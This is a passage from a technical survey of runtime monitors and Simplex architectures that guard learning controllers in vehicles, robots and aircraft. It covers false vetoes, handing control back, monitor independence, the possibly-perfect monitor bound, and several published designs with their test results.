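Engineers can reduce false vetoes by making the monitor wait for several alarms in a row before it blocks a command. If the monitor runs ten checks a second and each has a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, acting on every alarm causes a false veto every ten seconds on average. Waiting for three alarms in a row reduces this to about one every 28 hours, but it delays the veto by 0.2 s, during which a vehicle moving at 18 m/s travels 3.6 m.

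This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which they often aren't. Glare on a camera can cause a false alarm at every check for several seconds, and waiting then only delays the false veto. Waiting can also make the monitor ineffective when the danger is real, as it did for several checks in the regional-jet tests by Hübener and colleagues.

### A robot arm that stops on an alarm

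In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (October 2026), Cao, Wu and colleagues measured this trade-off on a simulated robot arm. A neural network called π0.5 controlled the arm, using camera images and written instructions. Its tasks were to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and put a wine bottle on a rack. They counted the arm as unsafe if it left a box-shaped workspace.

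Their monitor does not test commands one by one. It uses a learned function B, which gives every state a risk score of at least 0, and of at least 1 outside the workspace. If B is valid, the score does not rise on average from one step to the next. The monitor collects evidence that it does. The evidence M starts at 1, and at each step

new M = M × (1 + λ × change in B)

The factor λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. It depends only on earlier observations and is capped to keep M from becoming negative. As long as B is valid, M cannot grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An alarm threshold of 10 therefore limits false alarms to 10 per cent of runs. To catch faults sooner, Cao and colleagues started the threshold at about 3.7 and let it rise to 10 over the 15 seconds of a run, which raises the guaranteed limit to about 27 per cent.

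An alarm triggered a protective stop, which set the motion command to zero and locked the joints. Cao and colleagues injected six faults that either turned the arm's movement away from the commanded direction or pushed its hand with a constant force. They tested each fault 30 times with the stop and 30 times without it.

| Fault | Runs with an alarm | Left the workspace without the stop | Left the workspace with the stop |
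|---|---|---|---|
| Movement turned by 90° | 24 | 12 | 2 |
| Turned by 90°, and small commands have no effect | 24 | 12 | 0 |
| Turned by 137° | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| Turned by 180° | 25 | 24 | 5 |
| Push of 10 newtons | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Push of 25 newtons | 24 | 20 | 7 |
| All 180 runs | 137 | 83 | 19 |

The stop prevented 64 of the 83 exits (77 per cent). In one run with the wine bottle, the alarm came after 7.7 seconds, 2.6 seconds before the arm would have left the workspace. But in the drawer task with the 25-newton push, and in the bowl task with the two largest turns, the arm often left within 35 to 39 steps (less than two seconds at 20 steps a second), which was too little time for the evidence to build up. A direct check of the arm's position and speed near the edge might have caught some of these cases.

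The number of completed tasks fell from 12 to 10. The loss is small only because the faulty arms completed so few tasks anyway. Both lost tasks were in runs with the 10-newton push, which never drove the arm out of the workspace. Across all faults, at least 54 of the 137 alarms came in runs where the arm would have stayed in the workspace without being stopped, although the monitor had correctly detected a fault.

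A less sensitive threshold made the stop much less effective. The arm left the workspace despite the stop in 40 runs with a constant threshold of 10, and in 65 runs with a threshold that started at about 550 and fell to 10. None of the three settings raised a false alarm in 30 runs without a fault, but that only shows with 95 per cent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below about 10 per cent.

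The monitor also had an unrealistic advantage because it received 134 exact values from the simulator, including object positions, which a real robot would have to estimate.

### Harm from the veto itself

Full braking stops the vehicle before it hits the wall, but it may cause a collision from behind. Suppose a lorry is following at the same 18 m/s, and its driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². The vehicle stops in 27 m and the lorry in 50.4 m, so the lorry hits the vehicle unless it is at least 23.4 m behind. If the vehicle brakes at only 3 m/s², a gap of about 4 m is enough. But the vehicle then needs 54 m to stop, so the monitor has to act 27 m earlier, when it is harder to tell whether the controller would have braked anyway. A gentler fallback therefore tends to cause more false vetoes, though each does less damage.

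Giving the monitor responses of different strengths can help. *LEANSAFEHRC* (Rashid, 2026) defines four for a robot that works beside people: continue, reduce speed, protective stop and emergency stop. The monitor classifies the risk from measurements such as distance, speed and contact force, and chooses the least restrictive response permitted at that risk level. A computer-checked proof establishes that the monitor always follows these rules, but it does not cover the sensors or establish that the thresholds are right. The rules also permit an emergency stop at every risk level, on the assumption that a stronger response is never less safe. This assumption is usually reasonable for an arm bolted to the floor, but not for a car that a lorry could hit from behind.

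The fallback may also control the plant less well than the learning controller does. Hofsäß and Holzapfel (2024), in *Runtime Monitoring of Flight Control with Incremental Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion*, raise this problem for new types of aircraft. An unexpected gust can push the aircraft out of the envelope in which the fallback is meant to work. A simple monitor would then switch to the fallback, even though the main controller was working correctly. Their monitor keeps the main controller active in this case, so it has to tell a disturbance from a control error. They analysed its missed detections and false alarms in simulation.

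Auto GCAS is designed not to intervene when doing so could make matters worse. It stays inactive if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because a navigation fault could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. It also stays inactive, and informs the pilot, when the aircraft is too slow for the recovery manoeuvre. An alert pilot can take extra care during these periods, but a learning controller may not be able to, so it would be safer to let the controller operate only while the fallback is available.

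### Giving control back

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two ways of ending an intervention. An unlatched monitor returns control as soon as the condition that triggered the veto has passed. A latched monitor keeps the fallback active until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed time elapsing, the plant reaching a particular state or an operator assessing the problem. Auto GCAS is latched for a short time and releases the aircraft once its course is clear of the ground.

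An unlatched monitor can switch rapidly between vetoing and allowing commands, which engineers call chatter. Suppose the vehicle is on an open track with a speed limit of 20 m/s, and the controller always proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². At 20 m/s the monitor vetoes the proposal and brakes at 6 m/s² for one step, which reduces the speed to 19.4 m/s. The next three proposals pass, the speed returns to 20 m/s, and the monitor brakes again. The passengers feel a jolt every 0.4 seconds, and the brakes wear out quickly.

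Hysteresis, using different thresholds for taking control and returning it, slows this cycle. If the monitor returns control only at 18 m/s or less, the vehicle brakes to 17.6 m/s and then takes 1.2 seconds to reach the limit again. The cycle now lasts 1.6 seconds, but the speed varies by 2.4 m/s instead of 0.6. Hysteresis cannot end the cycle, because the controller still proposes the same acceleration. Designers can instead blend the two controllers' commands near the boundary, or use a safety filter that reduces the proposed acceleration just enough to hold 20 m/s.

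A minimum time between switches also limits chatter, but it must apply only when returning control to the learning controller. If it also delayed the next veto, the vehicle could hit the wall before the monitor was able to intervene. After several vetoes in a short time, it makes sense to keep the fallback in control until someone has found the cause, since a controller that keeps producing unsafe commands is unlikely to improve with time.

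The plant should therefore be well inside the safe set before control returns, and the controller's current proposals should pass the test. Even if both conditions hold, the controller's memory can cause trouble. Many conventional controllers add up past errors to remove a persistent offset. This sum can keep growing while the fallback is running, and the controller may then issue a large, abrupt command when it regains control. Engineers can reset or freeze the sum in a conventional controller, but they may find it much harder to know what to reset in a neural network with a memory.

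Correcting for the fault before the restart can help far more than waiting. Cao and colleagues used recorded movements to estimate how each fault distorted the robot arm's commands, then adjusted the network's output to compensate. When they repeated the 180 faulty runs, the arm completed 101 tasks instead of 12 and left the workspace only once. But an early stop can leave too little data for a good correction. In the bowl task with the two largest turns, the sensitive threshold stopped the arm after 23 to 38 steps, and only 1 of 20 runs succeeded after the correction. With the constant threshold, which let the arm move longer, 16 of 20 succeeded.

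## What makes a monitor independent

A veto protects the plant only if the monitor and the fallback still work despite whatever misled the controller. A common-cause failure occurs when one fault or mistaken assumption defeats both the controller and the monitor. Running the monitor on separate hardware does not rule this out, because the monitor may contain the same mistake as the controller or read the same faulty sensor.

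### Four levels of separation

The monitor needs its own requirements. If engineers derive its rules from the document that describes the controller, a mistake in that document ends up in both. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe a case from February 2005, when two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the aircraft used commands from whichever seemed healthier, but that computer could not send anything to the pumps. A separate device tracked the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. A single misconception about what makes a fuel computer healthy had disabled both the pumping and the alarm. Littlewood and Rushby prefer a monitor that checks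 a property from the safety case (the structured argument that the aircraft is safe), such as how the fuel is spread among the tanks. That check could have raised an alarm quite early in the flight.

The monitor also needs its own sensors and its own model of the plant. In October 2008 an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because its software did a poor job of filtering spikes from the angle-of-attack data. There was no second, differently written version as a backup. Sharing a model is just as dangerous. If the vehicle's controller and monitor both assume dry-road braking on a wet road, the monitor will approve a command that causes the vehicle to hit the wall.

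If the controller and the monitor share a computer, the controller can delay the monitor without changing its code. A large network can occupy the memory for so long that the monitor misses its deadline, and at 30 m from the wall, a delay of a tenth of a second was enough for an approved command to cause a crash. An attacker who takes over the operating system they share can also switch the monitor off.

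Finally, the monitor needs a path to the actuators that the controller can't obstruct. If both send commands over the same data bus, a faulty controller can flood the bus with messages and block the monitor's braking command. Even with separate paths, both rely on the vehicle's only set of brakes, so the monitor can't stop the vehicle if those brakes fail.

### No way around the monitor

Under the no-bypass rule, no command may reach an actuator unless the monitor has checked it. The safest way to enforce this is to wire only the monitor's side to the actuators, so that the controller can do no more than propose commands. Relying on the controller's software to call the monitor before each command is much weaker, because a fault in that software can make it skip the call.

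Some ways around the monitor are easy to overlook, such as a maintenance port that may connect directly to the motors. The controller may also be able to overwrite a proposal after the monitor has approved it, so the monitor should copy the proposal, then check and send the copy. The controller must not have write access to the memory that holds the envelope. If no proposal arrives in time, the monitor should hand over to the fallback, because otherwise the last command stays in force without a new check.

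### Two isolated systems on one chip

Airbus gives its command and monitoring channels separate processors and power supplies, but a small robot may not have room for that. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) put a neural network and its monitor on one chip and separate them with a hypervisor, a thin layer of software that divides a computer into virtual machines and controls which memory, processor cores and devices each may use. The neural network runs under Linux on one virtual machine, while the monitor and a simple fallback controller run on the other.

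They first tried this on a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a rotating arm, which a motor has to keep upright. The network has no access to any device in the control loop. It receives the pendulum's state from the monitor's side and returns a proposed motor command. The monitor computes a single number,

instability index = xᵀPx

Here x is the state, measured from the upright position, and P is a matrix fixed in advance. The index is zero when the pendulum is upright and still, and according to the model, the fallback can recover from any state where the index is below 1. The fallback takes over when the index reaches 1 or the network misses a deadline, and the network regains control once the index falls below 0.1. When someone pushed the pole hard, the network drove the pendulum towards instability, and the monitor switched to the fallback, which brought the pendulum back.

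The loop runs every 4 ms, and in 10,000 samples the slowest exchange with the network, including its computation, took 3.976 ms. That leaves a margin of 0.6 per cent, and an exchange outside the sample could take longer. A late answer should reduce performance rather than safety, though, because the monitor then switches away from the network.

A more serious gap is that the monitor checks the pendulum's current state, not the state the next command would produce. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting that next state. They left the prediction out because they had limited time and computing resources and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and they never saw the omission cause a failure. The design therefore meets the no-bypass rule only in its wiring, because every command passes through the monitor's side but takes effect without the monitor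 testing it first.

The second test used a rover in a corridor about 20 m long. Its monitor measures distances with lidar, a laser scanner, and limits the speed to 1.5 m/s and then 1 m/s as obstacles get closer. In the innermost zone it stops the rover until a person allows it to continue. More than 99 per cent of 10,000 test messages made the round trip between the two virtual machines in 10 microseconds or less, which is negligible compared with the 100 ms cycle. When the team threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor issued a stop command within one cycle.

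A simulated attack doubled the network's output from outside, which raised the top speed from 1 to 2 m/s. The rover weaved along the corridor, but the monitor repeatedly slowed it, and it reached the end without an emergency stop. This was a fair test of the speed zones but hardly tested the isolation, because the simulated attacker used a purpose-built channel and never tried to break out of the virtual machine.

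The attack also exposes a dependence that the hypervisor can't remove. Nesti and colleagues made the zones at the rover's sides small to avoid needless stops in a corridor two metres wide, and justified this by the network's speed limit of 1 m/s. But that limit is part of the untrusted side, and the attack changed it. The two sides also share a chip, the hypervisor and a lidar, and a lidar fault could give both the network and the monitor wrong data. Three of the seven authors have ties to Accelerat, the company behind the hypervisor, so a test by outsiders would be welcome.

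### A monitor that may be perfect

Engineers usually can't work out how much safer a monitor makes the plant by multiplying the controller's probability of failure by the monitor's, even when the two are well separated and nothing connects them.

Suppose one situation in 100 is hard, and the controller and the monitor each fail in a tenth of the hard situations and in none of the easy ones. Each then fails in one of every 1,000 situations. If their failures are independent within the hard situations, both fail in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all situations, or one in 10,000. Multiplying their overall failure rates gives one in a million, which is too low by a factor of 100, because the controller fails only in hard situations, where the monitor is also more likely to fail.

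Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking a different question about the monitor. They call a monitor perfect if it will never miss a dangerous failure, however long it stays in service. Let p_A be the probability that the controller fails on a given occasion, and p_B the probability that the monitor is not perfect. Then

probability that the system fails ≤ p_A × p_B

The system fails only if the controller fails and the monitor misses the failure. A monitor that misses a failure is imperfect by definition, so system failure can't be more likely than the controller failing while the monitor is imperfect. Whether the monitor is imperfect was settled when engineers finished building it, so its imperfection, unlike a failure on a particular occasion, isn't evidence that the current situation is hard. The probability that the controller fails can therefore be multiplied by the probability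 that the monitor is imperfect to give an upper bound on the probability of system failure. The bound is cautious because it assumes that an imperfect monitor misses every failure.

The argument arose from work on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that the code is perfect, and a much simpler hard-wired system operates alongside it. For a controller that runs continuously, the failure rate per hour replaces p_A. A learner whose record supports a rate of about 10⁻⁵ would need a monitor with a p_B of 10⁻⁴ to reach the aviation target.

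Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple component with strong formal verification, so this monitor would be at the optimistic end. They admit that nobody has much experience of assessing such probabilities. The evidence would be a very simple design, a machine-checked proof and final tests without failure. One failure in those tests invalidates the claim, and engineers have to replace the monitor.

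The approach is attractive for a learning controller because p_B stays the same after retraining, although p_A changes. An ordinary miss rate depends on which dangers the controller produces, but a perfect monitor catches all of them.

Common-cause failures add a term to the bound. If mechanisms that the controller and the monitor share, such as a sensor, cause failures at rate M, the bound becomes M + f_A × p_B, where f_A is the controller's failure rate.

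| Controller's failure rate per hour | Probability that the monitor is imperfect | Shared failures per hour | Bound on the total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 0 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | about 10⁻⁸ |

Once shared failures make up most of the total, improving the monitor barely reduces it. In the last row, the monitor is a hundred times less likely to be imperfect than in the row above, but the total is only about a tenth lower. Littlewood and Rushby think good design can make the shared term small. For comparison, British nuclear guidance recommends against claiming a probability below 10⁻⁵ per demand for common-cause faults.

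The bound also depends on the monitor checking the right property. A proof that the vehicle's monitor applies the stopping-distance formula correctly does not support the bound if the envelope leaves out the lorry behind. A claim that the monitor is perfect also cannot cover noisy measurements, because their accuracy varies from one occasion to the next, so sensor errors need their own failure probability. Assessors' doubts about the controller and the monitor may also be linked. If the controller fails in testing because someone misunderstood the requirements, confidence in the monitor should fall too.

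In a fleet whose monitors all have the same design, a p_B of 10⁻⁴ means there is one chance in 10,000 that every monitor shares a flaw, not that one monitor in 10,000 is defective. If they do share a flaw, the fleet may have little or no protection from the start.

*Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, later extended the argument to a monitor that is only "quasi-perfect", which helps where a claim of perfection would be hard to defend.

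### The risk that the monitor adds

A monitor can also cause accidents through false vetoes, which need a separate calculation. Let f_V be the rate of false vetoes if the monitor is imperfect in this respect, and p_V the probability that it is. Littlewood and Rushby bound the false-veto rate by f_V × p_V, plus a term for shared mechanisms. With f_V at 10⁻³ per hour and p_V at 10⁻³, the product is one false veto in a million hours. The second row of the table allows only one missed danger in a billion hours, so if one false veto in 1,000 leads to an accident, false vetoes cause as many accidents as missed dangers.

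In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instruments went blank. A monitor had triggered a reset because the measured roll angle was changing by more than 40 degrees per second, which its designers considered physically implausible and treated as a sign of a faulty data bus. But the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor met its requirements, so a proof that it always met them would not have prevented the reset.

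### Guarding AI or trusting it

The possibly-perfect argument favours simple monitors. Bloomfield and Rushby build a general policy on it in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, updated June 2025). They contrast two ways of justifying confidence in a system that contains AI. Engineers can try to make the AI itself trustworthy through careful training, testing and internal safeguards, or they can trust it as little as possible and surround it with guards they understand.

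Bloomfield and Rushby prefer guards because nobody understands a large network well enough to vouch for it, but they see merit in both approaches and expect real systems to mix them. They are blunter in their 2025 position paper, where they call the alignment of opaque AI systems intractable.

The best case for an independent monitor is an unmanned aircraft that counts as safe as long as it stays inside a geofence. A conventional navigation system can check the position and a conventional guidance system can turn the aircraft back, so neither task needs machine learning. Sometimes engineers can change the task to make such a monitor possible, for instance by giving a driverless shuttle its own closed track.

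Bloomfield and Rushby concede that this no longer works on an ordinary road. A guard can use simple software to check a planned manoeuvre against the laws of motion, but it also needs the positions of other road users. If it takes them from the controller's perception system and that system has missed a pedestrian, the guard will approve a path that hits the pedestrian.

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, so it never determined where she was heading. A monitor that relied on this output would have had the same fault.

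A guard without machine learning can brake for whatever is directly ahead, but collisions take many other forms. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current automatic braking systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against side-on collisions at junctions. A guard with its own trained perception could detect more, but nobody can show that its perception fails independently of the controller's, because some scenes are hard for both. In San Francisco, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian under the wheels of a Cruise robotaxi, and Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included such a scene.

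They propose several layers of protection, as in nuclear power stations. A second AI system with different perception monitors the main one and intervenes early and gently. The last layer is a crude emergency backup without AI. Suppose the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The backup would detect only an obstruction and brake hard at the last moment, whereas the middle layer could have changed lanes much earlier. The middle layer doesn't need strong assurance, because its job is to make emergency stops rare enough for passengers to accept.

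The design is sensible, but the strong guarantee still comes from the backup alone, so it covers only the hazards that a crude system can detect and avert. Those may be nearly all the hazards that matter for a geofenced aircraft, but a car in a city faces many others.

### Letting the controller supply the evidence

Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, try to avoid the perception problem by dividing the work differently. They want a monitor that engineers can verify, that rarely intervenes unnecessarily and that catches most real dangers, and they argue that a conventional car monitor can't meet all three requirements. In snow, for example, lidar beams bounce off the flakes, so a simple monitor either stops the car for the snow or ignores so many nearby reflections that it misses a motorcycle. Software that can tell snow from a motorcycle is harder to verify.

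In one design, the controller has to prove to the monitor that its command is safe. It sends a certificate containing the proposed command and a selection of lidar readings that support it. The lidar unit signs each reading cryptographically, so the controller can choose among readings but cannot invent them. For example, to accelerate at 2 m/s² from 18 m/s towards a wall, a vehicle's controller would have to submit readings from at least 29.41 m away that cover the whole width and height of its lane.

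The monitor checks that every point lies beyond the stopping distance, that the points extend to the edges of the lane, and that the gaps between them are small. Each reading is evidence that the straight line from the sensor to that point is clear. An obstacle larger than the gaps would have blocked some of those lines, leaving a larger gap that the controller had no readings to fill. The controller can use any algorithm to remove readings caused by snow, because the monitor only has to check the result.

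The monitor took 32 lines of code. The controller's side took 2,162, all but 98 of them in two general-purpose libraries. Jackson and colleagues proved the monitor's code correct by hand and used an automated solver to check the geometric argument for up to 100 points. On a one-tenth-scale car, the monitor accepted certificates while confetti fell in front of the lidar. When the researchers altered the controller so that it wrongly discarded thin obstacles (plastic cables standing in for fallen branches), the monitor rejected the certificate. These were demonstrations, and the paper gives no rates of missed dangers or false vetoes.

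In this design, the monitor has no independent access to the measurements. If a bug prevents the controller from assembling a good certificate, the monitor vetoes a command that may be safe, which is a problem wherever a veto carries risk. The monitor must also trust the sensor, and because it and the controller rely on the same lidar, a lidar fault can mislead both. The signature should also cover the time of each reading, or a faulty controller could resubmit a reading from a second ago, when the path was clear.

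By design, the monitor misses some obstacles, such as a pole thinner than the permitted gaps, and it treats a paper bag like a rock. The approach also requires a controller that can supply the evidence for its decisions, which a single network that turns images directly into steering commands may be unable to do.

### Cooperation in perception

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the separation further. It builds on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, whose safety layer detects obstacles with a conventional lidar algorithm. Engineers can prove that this algorithm finds every obstacle above a certain height at a given distance. If the learned system misses one, the safety layer stops the car. But the safety layer has no information about where the lanes are, so it also brakes for harmless objects beside the road.

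The new design adds two links, one of which carries information from the safety layer to the learned system. When a plan is unsafe, the safety layer reports the obstacle and requests a new plan before it overrides anything. If the new plan passes the same test, the safety layer accepts it. Otherwise, it brakes. This link is easy to justify because the car still never follows an untested plan.

The other link is more controversial because it lets the safety layer use the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries. The safety layer then brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in the next lane and ignores the rest. Bansal and colleagues allow this only for functions that are independent of obstacle detection, meaning that neither feeds into the other. They prohibit using anything upstream of the learned obstacle detector, because a fault there could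 cause errors in both the detector and the safety layer.

They tested the lane link in a driving simulator, with ten runs per case and a learned system they had made blind to the obstacle. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the car crashed in every run without protection and in none with either safety layer. With the obstacle in the next lane, the car completed the route in one of ten runs with the older design and seven of ten with the new one, again without collisions. They tested the replanning link separately, in another simulator whose planner could accept constraints, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs. They have not yet tested both links in one system.

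The guarantee assumes working sensors, stationary obstacles and correct lane detection. Bansal and colleagues defend the last assumption by comparing lane detection to the brakes, arguing that a car that can't find its lane is unsafe anyway. But a car with working obstacle detection in its safety layer might still stop in time after losing its lane. In the new design, the same lane error can make the system place a real obstacle in the next lane and cancel the emergency stop.

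Their formulas show how much this can matter when the learned system gets both the lane and the obstacle wrong. For example, suppose the lane error alone leads to a failure with probability f₁ = 0.1, the missed obstacle leads to a failure without a safety layer with probability f₂ = 0.9, and the lane error corrupts the safety layer with probability f₃ = 0.5.

| Design | Probability of failure when both are wrong | With these values |
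|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.91 |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 0.10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.505 |

Bansal and colleagues describe the extra risk as marginal, which is true only if f₃ is small or such double errors are rare. The errors may not be rare, because the definition of independence forbids any path between lane detection and obstacle detection but permits a common source that feeds both. In the simulated car, one end-to-end network produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar, so low sun on a wet road could cause errors in both at once.

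## Simplex architectures: switching to a trusted controller

Synergistic Simplex and the hypervisor experiments both build on the Simplex architecture, which was not originally designed for learning controllers. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presents it as a way for factories to update their control software without stopping production. The paper describes a line manager who blocked an improvement that had worked in a pilot plant, because the last change to the control code had shut the process down.

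Critical systems often run the same software on several computers and use the majority's output, but voting doesn't help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade only a minority of the computers, the rest outvote them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new software has a bug, the plant fails. Simplex tests the plant's behaviour instead of comparing commands, so two controllers may disagree as long as both keep the plant within its requirements. Sha and colleagues demonstrated the design on an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to put bugs into the controller while it was running. They report that these changes could improve the control but not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies the design to a coating process used in chip manufacturing.

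The design has three parts. The advanced controller performs well but nobody has proved it safe, so a learning controller fits this role. The baseline controller is a simple fallback that engineers have verified. The decision module, which is the monitor, selects which of the two controls the plant.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates the idea with sorting. A fast, unverified program sorts a list, and a simple check confirms that the result is in order. If the check fails or the program takes too long, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead. Control commands often can't be checked for correctness this way, so Simplex only tests whether the plant would still be recoverable afterwards. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal control software is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control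 laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. While the normal software is in control, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

### Deriving the switching rule

A controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it brings the plant back to a resting point. Simplex also requires the plant to stay inside the approved envelope on the way. Engineers can prove this for part of the region with a Lyapunov function, whose value must fall until the plant reaches the resting point.

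Hobbs and colleagues give an example that fits a cart on a straight track. The cart has to stay within 1 m of a mark and move no faster than 1 m/s. If x is its position relative to the mark and v its speed, the baseline commands the acceleration −x − v, which pulls the cart towards the mark and damps its motion. The Lyapunov function is

V = 1.2x² + 0.2xv + 1.1v²

While the baseline is in control, x changes at the rate v, and v changes at the rate −x − v. Differentiating V therefore gives

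rate of change of V = 2.4xv + 0.2v² + (0.2x + 2.2v)(−x − v) = −0.2x² − 2v²

This is negative unless the cart is at rest on the mark, so V keeps falling. The states with the same value of V form an ellipse, which the cart can never cross outwards. If an ellipse fits within the limits, the baseline can recover the cart from any state inside it.

Hobbs and colleagues use the ellipse V = 1, which lies within the limits on position and speed. However, at some points on it the baseline controller would need an acceleration of 1.27 m/s², but the example allows only 1 m/s². The proof therefore covers only states with V up to 0.62.

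The decision module predicts the state one step after the advanced controller's command, and the baseline takes over if V would exceed 0.62. Suppose the cart is 0.5 m from the mark and moving away at 0.3 m/s, so that V is 0.43. The advanced controller commands an acceleration of 1 m/s² away from the mark for 0.1 s. This would raise V to 0.56, so the command passes. If the controller then repeats the command, V would reach 0.74, so the baseline takes over while V is still 0.56.

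If disturbances make the next state uncertain, the module can compute every state the plant might reach in one step. A cruder method checks only whether the current state is inside a region that engineers have shrunk by the farthest the plant can move in one step.

A Lyapunov function can make the switch happen much too early. The ellipse V = 0.62 covers about 43 per cent of the cart's permitted states, but full thrust in the right direction could keep the cart within its limits from about 92 per cent of them. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) uses a barrier certificate instead. A barrier certificate only has to show that the plant never enters the unsafe states, so it doesn't need to keep decreasing until the plant reaches a resting point. The paper's case study is a microgrid, a small local power network.

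Any such region depends on the model of the plant. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) addresses physical failures that change how the plant responds. It adds a monitor of model uncertainty, which can trigger a switch even when the plant is inside the region, and a baseline controller that tolerates such failures.

### What Simplex shares with the veto

The vehicle approaching the wall already has most of a Simplex design. Full braking is its baseline controller, the states with v²/(2b) ≤ d form its recoverable region, and its one-step test is the same as the one in Simplex.

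After a failed test, a veto rejects only that command, and the controller's next proposal may pass. Simplex instead transfers control to the baseline controller. In the original design, the advanced controller then stays disabled until a person turns it back on, so one bad command can end its use for the rest of a journey. Simplex needs a baseline that engineers have proved safe in advance, and a veto similarly needs a working fallback.

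Simplex doesn't need the operator's desired state or the controller's intent. Even if the controller's target is behind the wall, Simplex leaves the controller in charge until the vehicle reaches the edge of the recoverable region. Many Simplex designs also assume that the state is known exactly. Simplex therefore mainly covers the last of the four functions, and it transfers control instead of simply issuing a veto.

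### Neural Simplex: retraining after a switch

Automatically returning control to a network makes little sense if the network will repeat its mistake. Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), therefore retrain the network while the baseline is in control. At every step the network proposes a command, which goes to a simulation instead of the actuators. If the command would have taken the plant out of the recoverable region, the training algorithm penalizes it heavily. Otherwise the reward depends on performance.

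The penalty was essential in tests on a simulated inverted pendulum. Phan and colleagues compared it with the common alternative of replacing each unrecoverable command with a safe one and training on the replacement. With either of the two training algorithms they tried, the network trained on replacements produced an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while the one trained with penalties never did. This is probably because training only on the safe replacements gives the network no information about how bad its own commands were.

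The rule for switching back must keep the network from immediately triggering another switch. The decision module can simulate the retrained network for some number of steps and return control if no switch would occur. A simpler rule is to wait until the plant is well away from the boundary. In one experiment, a simulated rover has a top speed of 0.8 m/s and brakes at 1.6 m/s². At top speed, the baseline takes over when the nearest obstacle would be less than 0.41 m away. The network regains control only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, which leaves it at least five steps before another switch. A poor choice of these distances can cause frequent switching but not a collision, because the forward test still checks every command.

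The rover had to cross a field of 12 obstacles. The baseline controller took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, and each of the 70,974 steps it controlled provided one update for retraining the network. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the baseline at each stage of retraining, using the same 1,000 starting points each time.

| Retraining updates | Runs with an unrecoverable command | Runs that timed out | Runs that reached the target |
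|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than another 3 million samples of ordinary training, probably because they came from situations the rover had actually met. But the obstacles never moved, so some of the improvement may not carry over to a different course. Even the best version produced an unrecoverable command in 8 of 1,000 runs, so it still needs the decision module.

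Phan and colleagues also tested a deliberately undertrained controller for an artificial pancreas. The baseline, which turns off the insulin pump, took over in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. Turning off the pump protects only against low glucose and makes high glucose worse.

### Black-Box Simplex: checking plans during operation

For linear plants with linear limits, engineers have a standard method for constructing a proven baseline controller and its switching rule. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) points out that they have no direct method for nonlinear plants. The paper's design doesn't require a proven baseline, because it checks the baseline's plans during operation.

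1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The baseline extends it into a sequence of commands, such as an escape manoeuvre.
3. The decision module checks whether the sequence is permanently safe. The plant must stay inside the envelope throughout the sequence and while repeating its last command forever, under every disturbance in the model.
4. If the sequence passes, the module stores it and sends its first command to the actuators. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the module sends the next command from the sequence it stored earlier.

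Suppose the vehicle is 30 m from the wall at 18 m/s and the network proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². The baseline follows this with full braking, and the resulting sequence would stop the vehicle 59 cm from the wall. The module stores the sequence and lets the vehicle accelerate. A tenth of a second later, the network proposes the same acceleration again. No sequence that begins with this command can now avoid the wall, so the module starts the stored braking and the vehicle stops 59 cm short. If a bug made the baseline propose gentle braking that ended in a crash, the module would reject that sequence too. The module might override the network unnecessarily, but the vehicle would still be safe.

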